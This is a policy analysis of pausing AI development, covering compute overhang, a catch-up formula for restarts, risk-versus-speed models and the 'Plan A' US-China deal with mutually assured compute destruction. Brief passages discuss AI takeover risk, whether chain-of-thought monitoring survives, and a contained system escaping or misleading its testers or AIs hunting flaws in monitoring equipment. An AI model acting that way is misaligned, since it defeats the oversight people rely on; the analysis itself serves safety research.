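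If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each takes nine tenths as long, the limit is 20 months. Davidson estimates that the need to retrain stretches the period from fully automated AI research to strongly superhuman AI by a factor of about one to three. Training time therefore slows a restart but doesn't set a firm limit on its speed. Developers can plan the first run during a halt, but they can't learn its results until they have done it.

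Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and extra chips do not remove the wait. The 2024 post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that, for this reason, developers may need nearly as long to work through much of an overhang after a halt as they would have needed to make the same progress without the halt.

How fast developers catch up depends partly on what the halt forbids. If it only caps large training runs, researchers can work through much of the sequence of experiments before it ends. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Only experiments that need runs above the cap to give useful results would have to wait. If the halt stops all capability research, researchers can't start any of these experiments until it ends. They would also have few new methods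 to use at that point if algorithmic progress depends on research compute, as it does in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

In an intermediate case, researchers are allowed to develop and publish methods that companies are not yet allowed to use. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that a developer who broke such a rule could start using the forbidden methods almost instantly.

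Developers can build up training data during a halt. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a pause in which companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. The two main weaknesses it lists are that companies might generate data early for later training and that people would keep making inference more efficient. A customer could even generate the data for a company by having the model attempt many problems, grading the answers and sending back the best ones.

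The project suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on records of customer use. Without such an agreement, data is probably the easiest of these inputs to prepare. Answers from a frozen model may be of limited use for training a much stronger one, but a large collection of graded solutions would still save time in the first weeks after the halt.

**Staff.** The 2024 post predicts that fewer people will enter the field during a halt, and Stein-Perlman thought that progress helps a laboratory attract and keep researchers. A company can keep its team by giving it other work, as Irving proposes, but people who spend three years on products may lose some of their skill at very large training runs.

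This limit weakens if the halt begins when models can already do most AI research. Eth and Davidson expect that, soon after AI research is fully automated, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Developers could then replace much of the missing labour by running these models on chips that had been serving customers. They would probably catch up faster from that level than from today's models, even with the same stock of chips.

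### Gan's catch-up law

Gan turns the relation between compute and speed into a formula. His model covers the takeoff period, which runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that surpasses top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. He measures capability, F, on a scale from 0 at the first of these milestones to 1 at the second. It grows according to the law

speed of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

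K is the developer's total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research, so xK is research compute. The exponent ε sets how strongly speed responds to research compute. If ε is one half, a developer needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. The factor φ(F) is research productivity, which rises with capability because stronger models are better at AI research. In Gan's scenario, it is ten times as high at the end of the takeoff as at the start.

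Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. The term (xK)^ε, which he calls research capacity, grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year.

Because φ depends only on capability, each level of F requires a fixed amount of accumulated research capacity, whenever the developer supplies it. If capacity is 1 at the start of the takeoff, it is 2^(t/12) after t months, and the amount accumulated by then is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. A takeoff that lasts 18 months without a halt therefore needs

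2^(18/12) − 1 ≈ 1.83 units.

Now suppose a halt covers the first 12 months. Accumulation begins at month 12, when capacity has already reached 2, and the takeoff ends at the month T for which

2^(T/12) − 2 ≈ 1.83.

The solution is T ≈ 23.2, so a 12-month halt postpones the end of the takeoff by about 5.2 months and shortens the takeoff from 18 months to 11.2. At the restart, research goes twice as fast as it would have at the same capability without a halt. The takeoff still takes more than half of the original 18 months because compute has less time to grow during it.

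Developers make up the lost time gradually. The first step above the starting level comes 12 months late. The delay falls to 7.4 months a quarter of the way up the scale, about six months at the halfway point and 5.2 months at the top. Gan counts the halt as using 12 months of a country's lead because a rival could overtake at one of the early levels before the leader has recovered.

The same formula gives results for halts of other lengths, all beginning at the start of the takeoff:

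| Length of halt | Delay at the end of the takeoff | Length of the resumed takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 14.4 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 11.2 months |
| 24 months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 36 months | 21.6 months | 3.6 months |

A longer halt delays the end of the takeoff by a larger share of the halt's length, because developers can never recover more than the 18 months that the takeoff would have taken. However, the takeoff that follows is much shorter. Starting the halt later has a similar effect. A 12-month halt that begins in month 12 delays the end of the takeoff by 9.3 months, but developers then make six months' worth of progress in 3.3 months.

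Stein-Perlman's two models are limiting cases of this law. If compute doesn't grow during or after the halt, a 12-month halt delays everything by 12 months, as in his first model. The faster compute grows, the closer the outcome is to that of his second model.

### What the result assumes

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a companion paper that uses the same law, labels the growth of compute and the exponent as assumptions. Its 18-month takeoff comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered the figure as an example and stressed its uncertainty about takeoff speed. Gan cites published forecasts from the same group, with medians from 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecaster. The halt's effect is very sensitive to the length of the takeoff. In Gan's formula, a 12-month halt at the start of a nine-month takeoff postpones its end by 8.1 months,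 but the same halt at the start of a 36-month takeoff postpones it by only 2.0 months, because developers have much longer to catch up.

Changing the other two numbers affects the result less. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the latest measured rate for the installed stock, the 12-month halt gains 6.6 months instead of 5.2. The exponent may also be too low. Forethought reports an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. That implies an exponent of about 0.7, which reduces the gain to 4.0 months.

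The assumed tenfold rise in research productivity does not affect the final delay, because Gan fits the law to an 18-month takeoff whatever the size of the rise. The share of compute that goes to capability research, one half in his scenario, does not affect the delay either, as long as it is the same before and after the halt. A developer in a race might raise that share, and if every chip went to capability research from the day of the restart, the final delay would be only 2.6 months.

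The law leaves out the time training runs take, the skill developers lose by missing a year of practice, and any effect of the halt on investors' willingness to fund compute. These omissions make the restart look too fast. The law also leaves out methods developed while capability stands still, which makes the restart look too slow. If the halt stopped all capability research, the first three omissions probably matter more, and the true delay would be longer than the formula gives. If the halt capped large runs but research teams kept working, the methods they stored up could well outweigh the lost practice.

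After the three-year halt, with five to eighteen times the chips, research would restart at 2.2 to 4.2 times its old speed if the exponent is 0.5, and at 3.1 to 7.6 times if it is 0.7. These speeds assume that the developer has no shortage of anything else. Actual progress would very likely be slower in the first months, before the first large run has finished.

### When a fast restart loses time on balance

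*Against "argument from overhang risk"* mainly argues that safety researchers may have more time with a halt than without one, even if progress afterwards is much faster. The post traces the opposing view, that a halt does net harm, to two claims. One is that people will learn most about safety from models close to superhuman ability. The other is that progress after a halt is so much faster than the continuous progress it replaces that, at any given level of capability, safety research is further behind than it would have been without the halt.

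The post sets the first claim aside and disputes the second. It compares a path where capability rises by one point in each of ten periods with one where it stays at zero for nine periods and rises by ten points in the last. The second path looks worse if one knows that danger begins at ten points, but it may look better if danger begins at two or seven, since the smooth path reaches those levels much sooner. The comparison also assumes that developers would gain all ten points at the end and that lessons from the safer models carry over to the dangerous ones.

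By Gan's numbers, a 12-month halt gives researchers 12 more months with the model that exists at the start of the takeoff, but they lose 6.8 months with stronger models because the takeoff shrinks from 18 months to 11.2. The halt is therefore a net loss of useful time only if the lost months are worth, on average, more than about 1.8 times as much as the gained months. For a three-year halt, the threshold is about 2.5 times.

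A critic might reply that the last months matter far more than that. Without a halt, developers cross the upper half of the capability scale in only 2.9 months. A 12-month halt reduces this to 2.1 months, a fairly small loss, but a three-year halt with unchecked growth in compute reduces it to 0.8 months. If researchers can do their most important work only on models from that upper half, a long halt could take away most of the time they have for it.

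The post argues that such a fast restart is unlikely. If an ordinary takeoff would last a couple of years, developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most, for the halt to result in much lost time. The post also argues that a halt would probably slow the growth of nearly everything developers need, from chips to staff. A sharp jump would be more plausible if the halt held back one input while all the others kept growing.

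The post and Gan disagree most on this point, because Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months regardless of the halt. Income from inference makes a collapse in chip orders less likely than the post suggests, but such fast growth during a halt also seems unlikely. The restart would therefore be slower than in the last row of Gan's table and faster than the post expects.

The post also treats a shortage of AI hardware in 2023 as very strong evidence against a jump, but the evidence is weaker than that. If a lack of chips was holding developers back, a large stock of unused chips would be especially valuable to them at the restart. The shortage counts against a jump only if the halt keeps that stock from building up, or if developers then run short of something else.

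The post is more convincing when it argues that a halt gains the most time if superhuman AI would otherwise have arrived before the halt ended. In Gan's scenario, a two-year halt is still in force six months after the takeoff would otherwise have finished, so it delays the end of the takeoff by at least six months, however fast developers move afterwards.

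## When a faster restart is more dangerous than no halt

Fast progress after a halt does extra harm only if the same gain in capability is riskier when developers make it quickly, which is the third premise of the overhang argument. The fifth premise is that safety work done during the halt does not make up for this added risk.

### The case that opponents made in 2023

Opponents of a halt combined these two premises in 2023. Researchers make AI systems safe largely by trial and error: they notice a fault, try a correction and test the result. The opponents argued that a halt would harm this process both while it lasted and afterwards. During the halt, researchers could test their ideas only on models about as strong as GPT-4, which already behaved fairly well. When it ended, the overhang would make capabilities jump, leaving little time to correct one model before the next arrived. Researchers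 would also get less help from AI, because a well-tested model can help check a slightly stronger successor but may be of little use for checking a far stronger one.

To support their claim about research, the opponents pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose system to study and relied on theory and small experiments. They thought that little of this work proved useful for language models and that some of it spread mistaken ideas. They expected a halt to bring back similar conditions. For hardware, they assumed that performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, which gives a 16-fold gain over a ten-year halt. At the 49% annual improvement that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the same gain would take about seven years.

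Some respondents accepted that a jump would be bad but gave more weight to the total time available. If alignment is hard, and work on current models helps with later ones, a moderate delay may be worth a modest overhang. Another reply was that chip prices did not seem to be limiting the largest training runs, since nobody had yet spent a billion dollars on one. That was reasonable in 2023 but is a weaker argument now, since Anthropic alone spends several times that on compute each quarter.

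The opponents also believed that nearly all the risk of losing control of AI came from sudden jumps, and that progress would be gradual unless a halt disturbed it. If both beliefs are true, a halt would remove little risk and add much more. By 2026 it was harder to assume that progress would be gradual. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts put the takeoff period at 18 months or less even without a halt, so the choice may be between a fast takeoff soon and a faster one later.

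### How danger depends on speed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* introduced the distinction between state hazard, which builds up with time, and step hazard, which comes with each advance. Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that the philosopher Toby Ord calls step hazard "transition risk".

Suppose developers cross a certain range of capability in ten months, with a hazard of 1% a month. The cumulative hazard is 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, which corresponds to a 9.5% probability of catastrophe. If they cross the same range in five months, the total depends on how the monthly hazard responds to speed:

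| Effect of doubling the speed | Hazard per month | Cumulative hazard over five months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly hazard stays the same, as with state hazard | 1% | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| Monthly hazard doubles, in proportion to speed | 2% | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| Monthly hazard quadruples, with the square of speed | 4% | 0.20 | 18.1% |

More generally, let the monthly hazard be proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of progress and the exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly danger responds to it. The time needed to cross the range is proportional to 1/v, so the total hazard is proportional to

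v^ζ × 1/v = v^(ζ − 1).

A faster crossing lowers the total risk if ζ is below one, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals one, and raises it if ζ is above one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) derive this rule for technology in general in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In their interpretation, ζ is above one if running risky experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another.

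A fast restart therefore doesn't establish the strong conclusion that a halt is more dangerous than no halt. If step hazard per unit of time is proportional to speed, racing through the capability levels doesn't increase total step hazard, and it leaves less time for state hazard to accrue. The strong conclusion holds only if ζ is above one or haste does some other harm, such as leaving less time to learn.

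Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that faster technological progress often makes survival more likely. If danger comes from technology that already exists, a civilisation lowers its total risk by moving quickly to a level of technology where the danger is small. If there is no such level, catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed. In a later version of their paper (2025), they conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

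They are less sure about danger that comes from progress itself. A permanent halt removes this danger because the later experiments never happen, but a temporary halt only postpones them. According to a passage from the 2026 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises this risk if hazard is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", which means ζ is greater than one in the formula above.

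The 2024 version also considers how governments respond. A government that balances safety and consumption in the best possible way takes stronger precautions when progress speeds up. Once it has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration raises risk only if

ζ > 1 + β/(γ − 1).

Here β measures how effectively giving up consumption reduces the hazard, and γ, which is above one, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. The model requires β to be greater than one, so if γ is 2, the threshold is above 2. In that case, faster progress would not be more dangerous even if the hazard grew with the square of speed.

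That result depends on excellent policy and on safety measures that each protect against several experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates this advantage. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can cover many biological experiments, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Testing AI models is more like equipping each laboratory, because evaluators have to examine every new model.

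The paper's main results also assume that all technologies speed up together. In one of its examples, speeding up only one has the opposite effect. If safety measures improve at their own pace, accelerating a dangerous technology can reduce the chance of long-term survival from positive to zero. A halt to AI development tries instead to hold back one technology while protection against it improves. The general case for faster growth is therefore weak evidence against such a halt.

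### A halt in which nobody learns anything

Gan calculates what happens when a halt produces no safety knowledge at all. Compute keeps growing, so developers resume at a higher speed under the catch-up law described earlier. His model makes step hazard proportional to speed, so the halt leaves total step hazard unchanged. Only state hazard changes:

ΔH = δ × h(F\*) − ∫ h(F) × [t₀′(F) − tₚ′(F)] dF

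ΔH is the change in cumulative hazard. The first term is the exposure during the halt, which is the halt's length, δ, multiplied by the monthly state hazard h(F\*) of the model developers hold during it. The second term is the exposure they avoid after the restart. At each capability level F above F\*, developers would have spent time t₀′(F) without a halt but spend only tₚ′(F) after one. Multiplying this difference by the hazard at that level and summing over all levels gives the second term.

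During a 12-month halt at the start of the takeoff period, the held model has a hazard of only 0.00235 a month, so waiting adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard. The faster takeoff subtracts 0.201, mostly at the upper levels, where the models are most dangerous. The net effect is to lower the cumulative hazard by 0.173 and the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%.

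In Gan's model, the overhang makes the halt beneficial. This is surprising because the halt has every feature critics fear: unused compute accumulates, nobody becomes better at safety, and developers then rush ahead. If compute did not grow during the halt, developers would resume at their old speed, and the wait would raise the probability by about 0.7 points.

A later halt reduces exposure after the restart by about as much as an earlier one, but it adds more risk while it lasts because developers hold a more dangerous model. For a 12-month halt, the two effects cancel if it begins in month 12.8, and any later start raises the probability compared with no halt. Starting in month 15 raises it by 7.7 points. If the takeoff would take 36 months instead of 18, an immediate halt lowers the probability by 2.30 points, and a halt can start as late as month 30 and still lower it.

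Gan counts danger only until the takeoff ends, on the grounds that very capable AI still under human control might help align its successors. If the strongest models remained dangerous for years, reaching them sooner after the restart would reduce the danger less. He also holds the danger of the paused model constant, although better hardware would let it attempt and check more solutions to a problem. Accounting for this seems unlikely to reverse the result for an early halt, because the exposure while waiting would have to be about seven times as large to cancel the benefit. The size of the effect also depends on the 75% starting probability. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, and at 10% the same calculation gives a fall of only 1.2 percentage points.

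The assumption that matters most for overhang is that step hazard is proportional to speed. Gan acknowledges that if it rises more steeply, a fast restart could add risk. One can test this by replacing his assumption with hazard that grows with the square of speed, while leaving the danger of progress at its usual speed unchanged:

| Halt at the start of the takeoff, with no safety learning | Probability if step hazard is proportional to speed | Probability if it grows with the square of speed |
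|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 12 months | 70% | 78% |
| 36 months | 62% | 95% |

The 12-month halt reduces the probability if ζ is below about 1.6 and increases it if ζ is higher. A longer halt makes both effects larger because developers resume at a higher speed. If compute grew more slowly than Gan assumes, the three-year figures would be closer to 75%.

Nobody has measured ζ for AI. It could be above one if evaluators had to test several new models at once, or if developers started training the next model before anyone understood the last one's faults. It could be close to one if each new model's danger came mainly from its own properties, regardless of when it was released. Haste seems dangerous largely because it gives people less time to learn. Gan's model already accounts for that through the growth of safety knowledge, so including it in ζ would count the same danger twice.

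### What safety research changes

In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later AI model by the same proportion. In his main scenario, laboratories normally spend 5% of their compute on safety research, and each month of it removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If the half of compute that normally goes to capability research moves to safety, safety research gets 11 times as much compute, but knowledge grows only 2.16 times as fast because returns diminish. If all compute goes to serving customers instead, knowledge grows at half its usual rate, since developers still learn from models in use.

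How developers use the chips therefore matters more than whether there is a halt. Gan compares two uses in ten versions of his model, which make different assumptions about how safety research works and whether danger continues after the takeoff. Moving capability research compute to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 to 68 percentage points, while using all compute to serve customers lowers it by 6 to 17. The table shows the reductions from 75%, in percentage points, for six of the versions.

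| Version of the model | Capability research compute moves to safety | All compute serves customers |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 54.8 | 12.3 |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 20.8 | 6.4 |
| Half of safety knowledge carries over across the takeoff | 41.9 | 9.5 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 48.7 | 12.3 |
| State hazard continues after the takeoff | 55.5 | 11.8 |
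| Safety research benefits from growth in total compute | 67.8 | 16.6 |

Gan starts each halt on the date that lowers the probability most, so an actual government or company would probably do worse. The inputs are also judgments rather than measurements. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project supplied the estimates of 75% at full speed and 40% under a system in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a 12-month halt with no growth in compute, and sets the productivity of safety research so that such a halt also gives 40%.

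The main scenario therefore assumes that a year of delay greatly increases safety. Its 54.8-point reduction follows from the AI Futures Project's judgment, so it isn't independent evidence for that judgment. The halt still removes almost 21 points in the version where research is a quarter as productive, which is a harder test of the fifth premise.

Safety research can also offset the added risk of a faster restart, even when that risk rises steeply with speed. If step hazard grows with the square of speed and safety keeps its usual share of compute, a 12-month halt breaks even when research is only about a sixth as productive as in the main scenario. A 36-month halt breaks even when research is about two fifths as productive as in that scenario. These thresholds assume that what people learn during the halt remains useful for stronger models.

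### Whether lessons from weaker models carry over

The 2023 objection is strongest about learning. A halt gives researchers extra time with a weaker model, but a fast restart then leaves them fewer months with stronger models, and they might have learned far more in those lost months.

In Gan's scenario, the 12-month halt raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 87% if nothing researchers learn during it helps with later models but everything they learn during the takeoff does. This happens even though step hazard is only proportional to speed. The halt leaves the risk unchanged if a little over a third of what researchers learn during it carries over. If developers move compute from capability research to safety research during the halt, they learn more, and only about a sixth needs to carry over.

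The opponents' history of the years before 2020 suggests that the share of research that carries over to later systems can be very low. However, researchers then had nothing like the language models that came later. In a halt that began today, they would have capable language models to study, and the next systems might be stronger versions of these. A method for inspecting a network's internal workings should also be more likely to apply to its successors than a fix for one model's particular fault. Under these conditions, it seems plausible that a sixth or a third of what researchers learn would carry over, though this is less likely if the next generation works very differently.

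Bostrom expects the most useful safety work to come after artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready to deploy. Before then, researchers have to work on weaker systems without knowing which design will matter. Once the real system exists, they can run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to help with their research. He expects progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, then fast for perhaps a year, then slower as the easier problems run out. This sequence is a reasoned assumption, not an estimate from data.

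For this reason Bostrom generally favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. He analyses the choice from the standpoint of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die each day, and assumes that successful superintelligence could greatly extend life. He counts deaths that advanced AI might prevent as a harm of waiting, so his preference for short pauses is not evidence that longer ones make AI more dangerous. He leaves weighing the interests of future generations for later work.

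In Gan's main scenario, halting as early as possible is best. To test the case for waiting, he assumes that developers return to their original pace after a 12-month halt, so that a faster restart does not affect the comparison. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, starting immediately is still best. If only half of the knowledge carries over, the best start is in month 2.1, but waiting until then gains just 0.03 percentage points. When both conditions hold, the best start moves to month 9.2, and the halt removes 47.9 percentage points of risk instead of 44.8. In these examples, the start date matters much less than whether people use the halt for safety research.

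Gan and Bostrom disagree partly because they would pause different things. Gan's model assigns a high state hazard to strong models during a late halt. Bostrom would prefer to study the finished system under restrictions before its developers run it at full scale, which could make waiting much less dangerous. His recommendation depends on developers being able to contain the system. If it could escape or mislead the people testing it, waiting would be as dangerous as a late halt in Gan's model.

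Bostrom also lists ways a halt could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to stop when stopping would be useful. Besides leaving an overhang, a halt may give society less chance to adapt to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the halt lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, where no government could control it. He also warns that a halt prolongs exposure to AI systems already in use and to other dangers that better AI might reduce.

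He considers a pause by a single leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. The leader may be only a few months ahead, which limits both the safety work it can do and the compute that can accumulate. He sees more ways for a government moratorium or an international prohibition to go wrong, including by lasting too long. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks their governments might still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

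Even a short pause after AGI exists could leave a hardware overhang of the kind Sandberg and Bostrom first described, because the developer could run many more copies of its finished system as soon as the pause ended. A late pause may give researchers the best system to study, but training would no longer delay a restart.

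## Whether to keep building chips during a halt: the dispute over Plan A

A government that halts the training of stronger AI models can also halt chip production or let it continue. Critics of halts usually treat the growing stock of chips as an unwanted side effect. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends building that stock on purpose. It proposes that the United States and China agree to hold back dangerous software advances for about a decade while their supply of AI chips grows thousands of times larger. The project and its main critic agree that the new chips would be dangerous if the deal collapsed, but they disagree about whether governments could remove the danger in time.

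### How the deal would work

Plan A is written as a year-by-year story, but the project offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the plan's aim as delaying superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, until the world is ready. In the story, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project gives something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan.

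In the Plan A scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029 and stop AI development for about six months. They then let companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In 2035 they halt at the level of top human experts. For the next five years, huge numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Development towards superintelligence restarts in 2040, but the governments aren't bound to that date and can extend the halt if alignment is still unsolved. Since the halt has no fixed end date, overhang matters to Plan A mainly because the deal might collapse.

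In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains how the two countries could monitor each other without relying on trust. The governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move nearly all of those into data centres that the other side can inspect. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, which the project calls total research transparency, but conversations with customers would stay private.

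### Why the project wants more compute

Governments can count and guard chips, but they cannot take back an idea once people know it. A secret project can copy better algorithms and run them on a small number of hidden chips, but it lacks the hardware for larger training runs, so it falls behind if those runs drive most of AI's improvement. Plan A is therefore designed to get most of its progress from compute. Alexander reports that the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

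Developers can also use extra compute to run safer but less efficient methods. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, in a chain of thought that people and other AIs can check for signs of trouble. Developers may find it more efficient to let models reason in internal numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call neuralese. Under Plan A, governments could forbid neuralese and let developers make up for the lost efficiency with more chips. Kokotajlo gives the example of a safe method that needs ten times the compute. At the plan's early growth rate of about fivefold a year, compute would grow that much in less than a year and a half. With a fixed stock of chips, the method would slow the work tenfold.

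Kokotajlo also suspects that most of the danger comes from new kinds of AI, because a new design can break the techniques researchers use to align and control models, while a bigger model of the same design adds only a little risk. More chips would also let more copies of an expert-level AI run at once, so society could get large economic benefits and much more safety research without a more capable model.

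The monitoring argument weakens as the stock of chips grows. The project's median estimate is that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. If that share stayed the same while the total grew a hundredfold, the secret project would have about half as much compute as the whole world had at the start. Inspectors would have to reduce the hidden share a hundredfold just to keep the amount of hidden compute constant. A secret project could become dangerous even though the open projects would still have far more chips.

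### How much faster a race would be

Tom Davidson raised the main objection in a July 2026 Forethought post. He compares the accumulated chips to dry tinder around a fire that is only temporarily contained. His estimate starts from the growth rates in the project's own supplement, which are 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033 and between 0.1 and 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040.

Three years of growth at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year add 2.1 orders of magnitude, so by the start of 2033 the world has roughly 100 times its 2030 compute. One more year at 0.7 and six years at 0.2 add another 1.9, for a total of 4.0 orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the 2030 level. The project estimates a fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute, which implies a speed-up of 5² = 25 times in 2033 and 5⁴ = 625 times in 2040. Davidson rounds the 2040 figure to 600.

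The result depends heavily on how strongly speed responds to compute, so the table also uses Gan's assumption that speed grows with the square root of compute. The table applies both assumptions to an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Date of collapse | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up at five times per tenfold compute | Speed-up with Gan's power of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
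| 2033 | 100× | 25× (about 15 days) | 10× (about 5 weeks) |
| 2040 | 10,000× | 625× (about 14 hours) | 100× (about 4 days) |

The later growth rate also matters. At 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, compute in 2040 would be about 2,500 times its starting level, and at 0.3 it would be about 40,000 times. Under the two assumptions about how speed scales with compute, the speedup in 2040 would then range from 50 to about 1,600 times. For 2033, Kokotajlo suggests that a process that would have taken a year might take perhaps a month, which is close to the speedup given by Gan's exponent.

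The starting growth rate of about fivefold a year may be too high. In the latest measurement, the installed stock grew 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a collapse after three years would make an intelligence explosion only about four to eight times as fast. However, Plan A encourages construction and expects AI to speed up the economy, so the stock could grow faster under the plan than it does today.

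A reader of Forethought's post pointed out that none of these calculations allows for steps that more chips cannot shorten. Suppose waiting for experimental results accounts for a tenth of the original year, or 36.5 days. Even if everything else went 625 times as fast, the process would still take 37 days. It would take about 50 days at 25 times the speed and about 69 at 10 times. The one-tenth share is only an illustration, but it shows that a small amount of unavoidable waiting removes most of the difference between the extreme estimates. A race lasting one or two months is much easier to believe than one lasting hours, and it would still leave governments very little time to respond.

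### Forbidden methods and additional racers

Algorithms would accumulate along with compute. Under Plan A, companies may study new algorithms but have to publish them, and a consortium set up under the deal decides which are too dangerous to use. The published but forbidden methods form an algorithmic overhang that any country could use as soon as it broke the deal. Davidson's speed-ups of 25 and 600 times do not include this overhang.

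Plan A also increases the number of possible racers. It is designed to let dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, which spreads power more widely and prevents any one company from controlling the technology as long as the deal holds. If the deal collapses, more companies and governments will have both the chips and the methods for a fast race.

China's position would improve the most. Under the plan, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040, China 20% and other countries 45%. Davidson thinks China could win a race from that position and that its victory could lead to a global dictatorship. He does not consider the objection decisive, because he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of AI takeover more than it increases the risk of Chinese domination.

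The harm from the extra speed depends on what would have happened without a deal. In one of Davidson's examples, an intelligence explosion would already have had a 99% chance of killing everyone, so a faster one can hardly be worse. In his opposite example, a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%. Plan A, which was meant to prevent an explosion, could then cause one.

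### The plan to destroy the new compute

The project's safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapses, each side destroys the other's new data centres, leaving both with roughly the compute they had before the deal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had earlier proposed a similar idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which is modelled on nuclear deterrence and aims to deter any state from trying to dominate AI alone.

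Plan A gives each country two ways to disable the other's chips. American chips would stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada, within easy reach of the United States. If China moved to seize the American sites, the staff would destroy the chips before leaving. The project hopes this would cause great economic damage without missiles falling on either country's territory. It argues that sites farther from the rival would make a battle over them more likely, or tempt both governments to leave them intact.

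Each country would keep some chips in protected storage, in proportions that match the balance before the deal. After the destruction, the United States would have 80% of the remaining compute, China 8% and other countries 12%.

Davidson doubts that the safeguard would work, for three reasons.

If an intelligence explosion takes weeks or less, inspectors who need several days to notice it may be too late. A country that broke the deal could also copy its best methods and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) to another site before losing its data centres. It could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment. Davidson would require AIs everywhere to refuse such work, though he admits that people who improve the equipment also need to study its flaws.

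Kokotajlo's answer in Plan A is to publish records of activity in the research data centres as the work happens. With monthly inspections, a company could cheat for a month between visits, and a few officials may not recognise dangerous training disguised as safety research. Rival companies would have every reason to study the public records. Publication would greatly shorten the delay in noticing a violation that appears in the records, but it would help less if a country had tampered with the recording equipment.

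A country planning to break the deal could disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and send troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own sites. This is harder to arrange with more than two powers. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, the United States could not destroy all of Europe's compute without China's help. China and Europe could then join forces and race ahead of the United States.

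Davidson's greatest concern is whether countries would be willing to carry out the destruction. In nuclear deterrence, countries keep the peace by not firing, whereas compute destruction requires the injured country to act, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return. If it does nothing, its economy survives for the moment. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and AI-run industry, which by then might make up most of the physical economy, because otherwise the other side could quickly rebuild.

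Carrying out the threat might not even help the country that kept the deal win. If the United States broke the deal, China's response would reduce its compute from a little over half of its rival's to a tenth. Davidson concludes that the threat works only while both governments remain convinced that a fast race could end in AI takeover. A new president might not share that conviction, and a government that hesitated for a few days could lose its chance to act. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but governments would have to give AI control of an act that could ruin their economies, and a false alarm could trigger it.

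Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous but considers this an advantage. If destruction were cheap, a government might threaten it over a trade dispute. He wants it to be so expensive that a country would use it only to prevent something worse, and he expects ordinary diplomacy to deal with smaller violations. In thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses to the plan, the programmer Vitalik Buterin similarly argued that a country has less power to abuse if it can only shut down everyone's compute, including its own, than if it can cut off its enemies alone. Davidson doubts that any country would use an option that also shuts down its own compute.

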